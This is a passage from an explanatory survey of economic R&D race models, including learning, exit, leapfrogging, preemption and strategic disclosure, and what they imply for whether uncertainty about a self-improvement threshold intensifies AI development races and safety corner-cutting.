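Developers can also slow down before they quit. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms adjust their spending as they learn. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, invest less and may eventually leave. Having more rivals tends to raise each firm's effort at any given level of pessimism, but it also makes firms grow pessimistic faster. An extra rival can therefore raise or lower each firm's effort at a given date.

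Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, derives a formula for a similar race. Each developer's effort equals its belief that the breakthrough is feasible multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain. Without discounting, the effort under certainty is

2λV(n − 1) / (2n − 1)

for n developers, where effort is proportional to the success rate and costs half its own square. That is 0.67λV with two developers and 0.89λV with five.

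Suppose one race has five developers, another has two, and belief starts at 50% in both. Each developer in the five-way race starts out working a third harder than each developer in the two-way race. By the time belief has dropped to 33% in the five-way race, it has dropped only to 44% in the two-way race, and individual efforts are equal. From then on, each developer in the five-way race works less than each developer in the two-way race.

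In this model, the spread of a developer's beliefs about λ does not affect its initial effort. A developer that thinks λ and zero are equally likely starts with the same effort as one that is sure of λ/2. Their efforts diverge as failures accumulate, because only the first can become more pessimistic. But in the one-off contest, uncertainty about λ lowered effort even though nobody learned anything.

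The developers in Hussain's model never quit completely, because they have no fixed running cost. Discounting makes later research cost them less while the prize keeps its value, so each developer's effort eventually settles at r/(nλ). Total effort is then r/λ, regardless of the number of developers. Hussain compares this pattern with research on cold fusion, which surged after an announcement from the University of Utah in 1989, fell when most attempts to reproduce the result failed, and continued at a low level for years.

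### What a rival's exit reveals

The models so far assume that developers agree on the odds of a breakthrough. In practice, each developer has its own experimental results and keeps them secret. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that start with different private evidence and afterwards see only whether the other is still competing.

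While a rival stays in the race, a firm can infer that the rival's evidence is good enough to justify staying, and possibly much better. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the evidence was only just good enough to justify staying until then. This is worse than the firm had assumed, so it suddenly becomes more pessimistic about the breakthrough. A firm that was already close to quitting then quits at once and regrets not leaving sooner. This regret is called the survivor's curse.

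Firms with different costs and prospects may therefore quit almost simultaneously, which would hardly ever happen if they shared their evidence. Moscarini and Squintani give the example of "fifth-generation" computers, which Japan's trade ministry, an American consortium, and British and European programmes all pursued from the mid-1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. This example is suggestive at best, because everyone could also see that the few machines produced had failed commercially. But if AI developers learned from one another in this way, the race could look stable until shortly before it ended.

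Secrecy can also make a firm leave too early. A pessimistic firm cannot see that its rival has strong evidence, so it quits when it would have stayed if the two had shared their evidence. In the 2007 version, Moscarini and Squintani compare the firms with a team that shares its evidence. When the firms' evidence differs widely and neither succeeds, they do as much research in total as the team would, but some of it comes later because the remaining firm does it alone. When their evidence is similar, both stay too long. On average, secrecy leads to too little research if the project is promising and delay matters a lot, and to too much if the project is poor or delay matters little.

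By contrast, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, find that hiding the outcomes of experiments never reduces the amount of experimentation and can increase it. Their players do not compete for a single prize, however, so one player's success takes nothing from another. When outcomes are public in such games, players tend to wait and learn from each other's experiments, and secrecy makes that harder.

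### The advantage of knowing less

Developers may also differ in how good their early evidence is. Awaya and Krishna consider an established firm and a startup that are identical except that the established firm is better informed. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins at least as often as the established firm, and more often if the startup would carry on when its own evidence was encouraging but the established firm's was not.

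In an example with the same prize, costs and even starting odds as the first, the established firm's evidence about feasibility is right 95% of the time and the startup's is right 75% of the time. If the established firm's evidence is discouraging, its belief drops to 5%, below the exit belief of 10%, and it never enters. A startup with discouraging evidence still sees a 25% chance of feasibility, so it enters and watches what the established firm does. If the established firm stays out, this startup leaves immediately, but one with encouraging evidence still sees a 14% chance and continues alone for up to 1.8 years.

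The two firms' chances differ only in that last case, which favours the startup. Overall, the startup wins 24.2% of the time and the established firm 23.6%. Without a rival, the established firm would succeed 47% of the time and the startup 44%. The reversal is small in this example, and better information still has value, since Awaya and Krishna show that neither firm could gain by making its own evidence less accurate.

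In this model, a developer that keeps going after a better-informed rival has given up is acting rationally on what it knows, though it may look overconfident or reckless to outsiders. Poor information can therefore keep a developer in a race that it would have left if it had been better informed.

### Too much research, then too little

Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race in which firms see each other's results and can pause and resume. Once either firm completes the first stage, both know that the project is feasible. The firm left behind then chases the leader if the prize is large and gives up if it is small.

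If a firm that falls behind keeps going, leading is worth less, so firms have less incentive to finish the first stage. Suppose each attempt costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.2 if the project is feasible. A firm that has fallen behind then keeps going only if the prize is above about 361. With a prize of 350, firms work on the first stage until their belief that the project is feasible falls to 40%. With a prize of 370, they stop at 48%. Firms with a belief of 45% would therefore keep working for a prize of 350 but not for one of 370.

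Firms competing for larger prizes are also tempted to let each other pay for finding out whether the project is feasible. With a prize of 1,000, both stop when their belief that it is feasible falls to 14%, although a single owner of the two firms would continue until it fell to 11%. Before they stop, they do more research than the owner would want, since a patient owner would run only one project at a time. Too much and too little research are judged here by the firms' combined profit, which leaves out any harm that success might do to others.

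### When progress cancels the pessimism

All these models depend on failure being informative. Moscarini and Squintani state this as a formal assumption, "No news is bad news". But AI developers do get news, such as lengthening time horizons and the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude does.

Such progress offsets the pessimism only if it would be less likely in a world where runaway self-improvement is infeasible. Suppose developers pass milestones at an average rate of a a year if it is feasible and b a year if it is not. Each milestone multiplies the odds of feasibility by a/b. Each year without the breakthrough multiplies them by e^(−(2λ + a − b)), because the time spent waiting for milestones also counts as evidence. To keep the odds steady, milestones must arrive at a yearly rate of

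(2λ + a − b) / ln(a/b)

The table uses λ = 0.2, two developers and even starting odds. The expected pace is four milestones a year if the breakthrough is feasible, and in each row milestones arrive at exactly that pace.

| Milestones a year if infeasible | Milestones a year needed to keep the odds steady | Belief after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no number is enough | 12% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 22% |
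| 2 | 3.5 | 87% |

In the first row, developers see impressive progress every few months but become exactly as pessimistic as if they had seen none. In the second, they see the progress they would expect on the way to success, but they still become more pessimistic because it does not make up for the missing breakthrough. They become more confident only in the third row.

Many AI milestones probably resemble those in the first row, since better coding and longer time horizons would appear whether or not the loop could sustain itself. Gains that grew from one development cycle to the next would be better evidence that it could, because in Burtsev's model they occur only above the threshold.

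Moscarini and Squintani sketch a version of their model in which good news arrives at a rate proportional to the discovery rate, so good news raises hopes and a lack of it lowers them. They find that one firm still leaves too early when the two firms' private evidence differs enough. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) replaces separate events with a continuous noisy signal, so belief can recover after falling. In such a model, a few good months could keep a developer in a race it had been about to leave.

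Progress can also raise the discovery rate. Suppose that, if the breakthrough is feasible, λ starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year as tools improve. The expected yearly gain, p_tλV, rises from 100 to 123 after one year, even though belief that the breakthrough is feasible has fallen from 50% to 37%. The gain then drops to 110 after two years and 52 after three, and the developers quit after 3.6 years instead of 5.5. Faster research outweighs the growing pessimism at first, but later makes it grow faster, because failing with excellent tools is stronger evidence that the breakthrough is infeasible than failing with poor ones.

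A developer with the uniform prior is sure that the threshold lies within a known range. It has no such reason for pessimism, because each level it rules out makes the next level more likely to be the threshold.

Developers can also grow pessimistic about a method while still believing the goal is achievable. In Das and Klein (2020), *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, firms choose between an established method that works at a known rate and a new one that might not work at all. When the new method keeps failing, they switch to the old one instead of quitting, and someone eventually succeeds. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) models a search with infinitely many possible projects. Disappointment with one project makes the unexplored ones look better, so the search may never end. An AI developer with many untried research ideas could likewise go on failing for years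 without reducing its total effort.

Pessimism also builds more slowly if rivals hide their results. The odds fall as e^(−2λt) only if each developer knows that the other has failed too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), AI firms see a rival's internal results only after a delay. A developer that learned nothing about its rival's results could count only its own failures. If it ignored the chance that the rival had already won, it would take 11 years instead of 5.5 to reach the exit belief.

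A developer might eventually get much clearer evidence that the breakthrough is not coming. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes companies that gradually improve a technology but may also find conclusive evidence that it cannot work. For self-improvement, the nearest equivalent would be gains that shrank from one cycle to the next even though AI did all the research and had plenty of computing power. Until AI does nearly all the research, a developer can blame the lack of takeoff on the remaining human work.

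## The fear of being just behind

In the models of growing pessimism, past work mostly does not accumulate, so neither developer can get ahead. When work accumulates, a developer can fall behind, and fear of this is the main reason to expect uncertainty to intensify a race. Yet in some of the earliest models of such races, a firm that is just behind quits instead of racing harder.

### When a small lead ends the race

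*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose discovery rates rise with the time they have spent on research. One firm alone would make money, but if both stayed to the end, each would lose money on average. So if either firm has a head start, however short, the other does not compete.

For example, suppose a developer's yearly discovery rate is 0.02 times the number of years it has worked. The prize is 100, research costs 10 a year, and nobody discounts the future. A lone developer takes 8.9 years on average to succeed and expects to gain 11.4. If two start together and never quit, one succeeds after 6.3 years on average, and each expects to lose 12.7. If one has a month's head start, the follower quits immediately, even though it would win 49.5% of the time if both raced to the end.

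The chance of success is low at first and rises later, so a developer that has worked for long enough would rather continue than quit, even against a rival that will never give up. Two developers that are level reach that point after about a year and a half. If one has a month's head start, it reaches that point while the follower still expects a loss, so the follower has to quit then. Both can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend money in the meantime.

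Economists had already found this result in races without chance, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that it also holds when discovery is random. A follower that could win by luck still drops out unless it has some prospect of becoming the favourite.

The result depends heavily on the prize being too small for two developers to both expect a gain if they stay to the end. If the prize in the example were 150, each would expect to gain about 12 by staying, and a month's lead would not drive either of them out. AI developers that expect an enormous prize may be in this position.

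### A chance to leapfrog

A follower can become the favourite if research has stages. Suppose that each of two stages costs 10 a year, that developers complete the first at a rate of 0.3 a year and the second at 0.2, and that the prize is again 100. The first developer to complete stage one can expect to gain 50 from stage two if it has no rival. The other developer then quits, because continuing would cost 10 a year for an expected gain of only 7.5 a year.

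Both competitors race until one completes the first stage, and each expects to gain 8.3. If neither could drop out, each would expect to lose 1.7. The chance of finishing the first stage first therefore keeps both in a race that would otherwise be unprofitable for two. If the first stage were automating AI research and the second were the takeoff itself, the race would be fiercest before anyone had automated research.

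Leapfrogging is also possible when firms learn of each other's progress with a delay. In another of the 1983 models, firms advance one or two steps in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but not what it is doing now. The first to reach the finish wins. If both reach it in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an equal chance of winning.

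The table shows average spending in one period when the leader has one step left, the prize is 100, one step costs 4, and two steps cost 9.

| Position of the follower | Leader spends | Follower spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| One step behind | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Two or more steps behind | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A follower one step behind quits 90% of the time and sprints the other 10%. If the leader always took the easier single step, the follower could draw level, so the leader sprints 82% of the time. A follower two steps behind cannot catch up before the leader notices, so it quits and the leader slows down.

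Halving the delay before firms see each other's progress halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete. As the delay shrinks towards zero, even a small lead becomes enough to make the follower give up. In this model, uncertainty about a rival's latest progress intensifies the race only when the two firms are nearly level.

### Effort near parity

Most developers have options between sprinting and quitting. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress is random and competitors can adjust their effort along the way. In the main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

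A small race of this kind shows why. Suppose a developer wins 100 by getting three steps ahead of its rival. Each developer advances at random times, at an average rate equal to its effort, and its cost per unit of time is half the square of that effort. Neither developer discounts future gains or costs.

| Gap in steps | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
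|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 31.8 | 15.9 | 52.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 84.1 | 0.5 |

With these costs, each developer's effort equals the amount one more step would add to its expected gain. When the two developers are level, a step adds 31.8. For a follower two steps behind, it adds only 4, because the follower would still be behind after taking it.

A developer that is level with its rival and then falls one step behind loses more than three-quarters of its expected gain, so it has good reason to fear falling behind. But once behind, it halves its effort, which economists call the discouragement effect. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, which extends the 1987 model to competitors that may differ in strength, finds a similar effect.

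Rivalry can matter even less than this. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) presents an earlier model in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When competition does affect the winner, it is only in the first stage.

The discouragement effect is not universal. Hussain points to Choi's model, in which a follower speeds up because the leader's success shows the project is feasible. In a laboratory test of the 1987 theory, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind.

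### The pull of waiting

A developer that fears being overtaken may still have a reason to wait. When the value of the prize fluctuates, a developer that waits can enter after a rise or stay out after a fall, so wider fluctuations make waiting more valuable. A rival makes waiting less valuable, since the prize may be gone by the time the developer acts.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) combines the two forces. Two firms watch the value of a patent fluctuate at random, and each decides when to start research. Starting is irreversible. A firm that has started has a constant chance of making the discovery per unit of time, and the first to succeed gets the full value of the patent.

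A firm with no rival does not start as soon as the patent is valuable enough to cover its expected costs. It waits until the value reaches that break-even level multiplied by β/(β − 1). When the patent's value has no upward or downward trend,

β = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²)]

where r is the discount rate and σ, the volatility, measures how widely the patent's value fluctuates. As volatility rises, β falls towards 1 and the firm waits for an ever higher value.

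In a 1999 version of the article, Weeds uses an example with a discount rate of 5% and a discovery rate of 0.2 a year. Each firm pays 1 to start research and 0.4 a year to continue. The article's formula gives a break-even patent value of 3.25. The table shows the patent value at which each firm would start.

| Situation | Volatility 0.15 | Volatility 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with no rival | 5.20 | 8.12 |
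| First firm to move, if it fears preemption | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| Second firm, after the first has moved | 5.25 | 6.48 |
| Both firms, if they wait for the best joint moment | 6.80 | 10.6 |

At the lower volatility, the firms will not both keep waiting, because one of them would gain by moving early. If it planned to move at 5, its rival would do better by moving at 4.9, and so on down. Each firm's incentive to move before the other disappears at 3.48, where being first is worth no more than being second. By that point, fear of preemption has removed most of the value of waiting, and the first firm starts barely above the break-even value.

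At the higher volatility, both firms may wait until the patent is worth 10.6, longer than a firm with no rival would. Each holds back because starting would bring its rival in. Once one firm is doing research, the other might lose the prize at any moment, which reduces the value of its option to wait as much as raising its discount rate from 5% to 25% would. If the patent is worth 7, for example, a firm with no rival would keep waiting, but a firm whose rival had just started would start at once. One firm's move can therefore set off the other's, and a long quiet period can end in a sudden race. In a 2000 version, Weeds calls preemption "double-edged" for this reason.

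In the high-volatility case, it is also possible that one firm moves earlier, at 4.11, because it expects the other to do so if it doesn't. Weeds argues that the firms are more likely to wait, since both do better that way. That is a reasonable guess about two firms that understand each other, but developers who distrust each other could easily end up moving early, which is worse for both.

In Weeds's examples, a higher discovery rate makes preemption more likely when costs are adjusted to keep the project's expected value the same, because moving first then gives a firm a better chance of finishing first. The examples also show that joint waiting is more likely when the value of the prize is more volatile.

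Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, generalise the preemption part of the argument. As uncertainty grows, the return that a lone investor waits for rises without limit. When investors move one after the other and fear preemption, the return that the first one waits for has a ceiling. If the second investor's arrival cuts the first one's income by 20%, and the second earns 60% less than a lone investor would, then by their formula the return at which the first invests approaches 2.5 times the break-even level as uncertainty grows. They also report that, for some parameter values, more uncertainty makes the first investor move earlier.

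In both models, the uncertainty is about the value of the prize, which everyone can see rising and falling. Uncertainty about where the self-improvement threshold lies is different, because a developer gains nothing from waiting unless it learns something in the meantime. If developers can find out how near the threshold is only through larger and larger training runs, one that waits has to rely on others to do those runs and reveal the results.

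### When any month might be decisive

Among these models, *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) may be the closest match for an unknown threshold. Two competitors make progress until the contest ends at a random moment, and whoever is ahead then takes the prize. If the prize is 100 and the contest lasts a year on average, being ahead for a month is worth about 8, whether the lead is a day or half a year. A competitor who is only slightly behind therefore risks losing the whole prize every month.

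In Liu's model, each competitor pays a fixed amount a year and can quit, but cannot spend more to go faster. It can make steady progress or take a gamble that might move it forward or set it back. For an AI developer, the gamble might be an untried way of training its models. Liu finds that a follower close enough to stay in the race always gambles, even if the gamble is worse on average than steady work, because steady work would keep it behind, where it cannot win.

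The table shows how far behind, in months of steady progress, a follower can fall before it quits. Running costs are 10 a year, the discount rate is 10%, and the gamble is on average as good as steady work. The standard deviation of progress after a year of gambling equals a year of steady progress.

| Average wait for the decisive moment | Gap at which the follower quits |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9 months |
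| 2 years | 18.0 months |
| 1 year | 18.7 months |
| 6 months | 17.6 months |
| 1 month | 11.7 months |

As the decisive moment gets closer, the follower at first tolerates a larger gap, because the prize is likely to come before the follower has spent much money. When the moment is very close, the follower has too little time to catch up and gives up at a smaller gap. The gap at which it quits is proportional to the randomness of the gamble. If the gamble were a tenth as variable, the follower would quit at one to two months behind, and with no randomness, the smallest lead would end the race.

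The leader may gamble as well. If the gamble is somewhat better than steady work on average, but not by enough to justify the risk at every gap, the leader works steadily while its lead is small. Once the lead is so large that the follower is close to quitting, the leader gambles to try to force it out. Both the leader and the follower can therefore become more reckless even when spending in the race is constant.

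### Fear of losing the balance of power

Governments may have stronger reasons than companies to fear being overtaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could produce both fear of being overtaken and "pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power."

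Part of their argument is that governments cannot count AI capability the way they count an enemy's planes and missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it was about to fall behind. Secret cyberattacks could make the comparison even less reliable, because a government might not know that a rival had compromised its systems.

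If AI can improve itself rapidly, a small lead might become a decisive advantage before a rival could respond. Rendall and colleagues think this possibility could lead otherwise responsible governments and developers to cut corners on safety. It might even tempt a government to attack a rival's AI programme, although they see several reasons to doubt that it would, including nuclear weapons and policymakers' tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

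Rendall and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which racing makes the balance of power harder to judge, and fear about the balance encourages more racing. But they do not model how the two sides would respond to each other, and in the models above, that response depends on the gap. A government that believes it is almost level has reason to speed up, while one that believes it is far behind might give up, gamble or seek an agreement. Uncertainty about the balance therefore intensifies the race only if it makes governments believe the contest is close.

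Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about the premises. Some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. China does not seem to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on exporting advanced chips, which a government determined to win such a race would probably not do. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying it already is.

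### Sprinting for an unknown date

The argument that developers will race harder because any month might be decisive also requires that extra effort now change who is ahead when someone crosses the threshold. A simple game shows how much this premise matters.

Suppose runaway self-improvement will begin in one of the next ten half-years, each equally likely, whatever the two developers do. They start each half-year level, and each can pay to sprint. If only one sprints, it is ahead for that half-year. If both or neither sprint, they have equal chances of being ahead. Whoever is ahead when runaway self-improvement begins wins 100.

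If the crossing comes in a given half-year, sprinting then raises a developer's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whether or not its rival sprints. The expected gain from sprinting is therefore 50 points multiplied by the probability that the crossing comes in that half-year. If everyone knows the date, that probability is 100% in one half-year and zero in the rest, so each developer sprints once. If nobody knows the date, the expected gain is only 5 points in the first half-year, but it rises with each half-year that passes without the crossing, because fewer possible dates remain.

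The table gives each developer's expected total spending on sprints. The last column assumes the same average wait as the middle one, but the chance that the crossing comes in the next half-year stays the same however long the developers have already waited.

| Cost of one sprint | Known date | Unknown date, ten equally likely half-years | Unknown date, constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
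| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

When a sprint costs 4, uncertainty raises the cost of the race more than fivefold, because both developers sprint in every half-year until the crossing. When it costs 20, neither is willing to sprint until only two half-years are left, and by then the crossing has usually happened. Uncertainty thus spreads the effort over more months but gives developers less reason to sprint in any one of them.

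If the prize is enormous, even a very expensive sprint is cheap by comparison, and the top row applies. This is the strongest argument for the view that uncertainty intensifies the race. Even so, the extra spending gives neither developer a better chance of winning, because the two sprints cancel out.

How long a lead lasts also matters. If leaks and copying erase it after a month, a sprint in the first half-year covers only one of the sixty months in which the crossing might come. The sprint's value then falls from 5 to 0.8, and a developer would no longer give up 4 for it. If leads never disappear, a sprint at the start covers every possible date, so its value does not depend on knowing the date. Uncertainty about the date therefore affects effort most when leads last long enough to be worth having but not long enough to settle the race in advance.

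The game also leaves out any response by the rival within the half-year. If a rival could see a sprint begin and match it immediately, neither developer would gain anything by sprinting first. As in Weeds's model, both might prefer to hold off. A developer a year behind may be unable to take the lead with any sprint it can afford. If so, the possibility that next month will be decisive gives it no reason to spend more, though it might still gamble.

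## Hidden progress and news of a rival's success

Whether a developer sprints, gambles or gives up depends on how far ahead of or behind its rivals it thinks it is, and it usually has to guess. This uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about the threshold where runaway self-improvement begins. Two developers could agree exactly on the threshold and still not know which of them is closer to it. Secrecy affects only the uncertainty about rivals, since a developer can hide its own position but not the threshold. Even if the two developers saw all of each other's work, they could have no idea how far they both had to go.

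### When ignorance is safer

So far, racing intensity has mostly meant spending, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) measures it by how much caution teams give up. In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

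A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to carelessness.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

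If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and its chance of success would equal that level. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

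The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity e | Range of capabilities μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

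Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In the first row, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5, while a team that knows its own capability x chooses x/2, which is at most 0.5. Even a team that knows it is strong cannot relax, because weaker teams are cutting their precautions to catch up. Their cuts compress all the scores into half the range, so a team that reduces its safety by a given amount overtakes a rival twice as often.

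Making all capabilities public increases the danger when capability matters a lot and enmity is high. In the third row, teams that know only their own capability take risks if it is below 2, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which has a 25% chance. If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the gap between the teams is below 1, which has a 44% chance. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information is safer, because the leader can keep its precautions if the trailing team does not much mind losing.

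Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but not always. With enmity at 0.5 and private information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% when μ is 2, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% when μ is 4. The risk can fall because, with more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI teams were close to not knowing their own capability, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. On that reading, uncertainty about the threshold protects against carelessness, and the protection weakens as developers learn what their resources can achieve. In the second row, teams learning their own capability is enough to raise the risk from zero to a third. But the zero depends on every team knowing μ and e and trusting the others to reason the same way.

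### Level or far apart

In this model, the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

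When capabilities are public and losing is as bad as a disaster, each state chooses a safety level of 1 divided by the product of m and its chance of losing, up to a maximum of 1. Two states with equal capabilities both choose 2/m. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster for capabilities between 0 and 1. The last row is for states that don't know any capabilities, including their own.

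| What the states know | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are level | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| The gap is 0.5 | 25% | 52% | 59% |
| The gap is 1 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Nothing | 12% | 35% | 46% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are level cut their precautions severely, especially if the race is decisive. If they discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. At m = 20, two states that don't know how their capabilities compare face a 46% risk, which rises to 90% if they learn they are level and falls to 14% if they learn they are as far apart as possible.

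States usually know something about themselves, so it is more realistic to compare public information with private information than with no information. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6. When two states know they are level, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 times the cut, so halving m halves the temptation. A state that cannot see its rival's capability is probably not level with it, so its behaviour changes much less as m falls. When luck matters enough, the safety gained from discovering a large gap outweighs the safety lost from discovering a small one.

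It is hard to say how decisive the race to self-improvement is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate a low m, meaning a less decisive race, with uncertainty about the research itself, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off. An unknown discovery rate fits that description, since either developer might stumble on the missing idea. An unknown threshold doesn't fit it, because if both developers have to reach the same capability level, whoever is ahead gets there first wherever that level is. The race can then be highly decisive even though nobody knows where it ends.

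The danger also grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, for example because both states run hazardous tests during the race. If the two contribute equally to the risk, each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. States that know nothing then halve their safety level, and at m = 6 the risk rises from 35% to 68%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the case of close rivals with two historical programmes. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival sped up in response. The contrast fits the model, but it is weak evidence because the two cases differ in many ways besides secrecy.

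### If a rival can do it

A developer that knows a rival's position knows how far ahead or behind it is. If the developer also doubts that the breakthrough is feasible, it can learn about the problem's difficulty from a rival's success. Choi studied both effects in a race with an intermediate stage. When a rival completes the stage, the developer is further behind, but it is also encouraged because it learns that the project is not as hard as it feared.

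In the earlier leapfrogging example, each developer completes the first stage at a rate of 0.3 a year and the second at 0.2. Suppose now that the first stage might be infeasible and, for simplicity, that neither developer ever quits. If the developers believe the first stage is feasible with probability p, each has a p/2 chance of winning. Once one developer completes that stage, the other has a 60% chance of completing it before the leader wins, and then an even chance in the second stage, so its chance of winning is 30%. The encouragement is therefore stronger when p is below 60%.

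The rival's success cuts the follower's chance from 40% to 30% if p was 80%, but raises it from 20% to 30% if p was 40%. The follower gains whenever p was below 60%, so the developers that had become most doubtful have the most reason to speed up. A follower that was about to quit may stay in the race, whereas a rival's small lead can drive followers out.

An episode from 2026 may be an example. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours suggested both that the problem was within reach and that someone else was about to solve it, so it is unclear how much OpenAI was motivated by encouragement and how much by fear of losing.

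The leader has reason to hide its success to prevent this response. Choi suggests that the model may explain why firms shelve innovations. But firms in the model cannot hide their success, because each automatically sees when the other completes the first stage.

### Success kept secret

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* models that choice. Two firms work on a first stage that may be infeasible. Each pays a running cost until it solves the stage, and neither can see whether the other has quit. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to compete in the second stage. The firm can instead withhold the solution and work on the second stage alone, but the rival may then solve the first stage too and get half of that reward.

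The only symmetric equilibrium has a "disclose-withhold-exit" pattern. A firm that succeeds early discloses at once, because its rival will stay in the race for a long time and might well find the solution itself. A firm that succeeds late withholds, because its rival is about to give up and disclosure would keep it in the race. A firm exits if it still has not succeeded after that. The encouragement that news of a rival's success gives in Choi's model therefore disappears late in the race, when a discouraged firm would need it.

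During the withholding period, a rival's silence could mean that the rival has failed or is hiding a solution. A hidden success would mean that the stage is feasible, so silence is less discouraging than known failure. But it would also mean that the firm is behind and can expect only half of the combined rewards. The possibility of a hidden success gives the firm reason to stay in the race if half the rewards, multiplied by its success rate in a feasible project, would cover the running cost. Otherwise, it gives the firm reason to leave.

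In the article's numerical example, the first stage has an 80% probability of being feasible, and if it is, each firm solves it at a rate of 1 a year. The rewards for the two stages are 1 and 0.2, so half their sum is 0.6. The table gives times in years for two running costs and compares them with what a lone firm would do.

| | Cost of 0.8 a year | Cost of 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms stop disclosing after | 0.10 | 1.35 |
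| Firms exit after | 0.29 | 1.54 |
| Total research by both before exit | 0.59 | 3.07 |
| Research by a lone firm before exit | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Chance that two firms solve a feasible first stage | 44% | 95.4% |
| Chance that a lone firm does | 50% | 95.0% |

At the high cost, two firms do less research between them than one firm would do alone. They quit while they still think the stage is probably feasible, because each fears that the other has already solved it and left too little to win. At the low cost, each firm continues slightly longer than a lone firm would, because it hopes that its rival has succeeded without revealing it.

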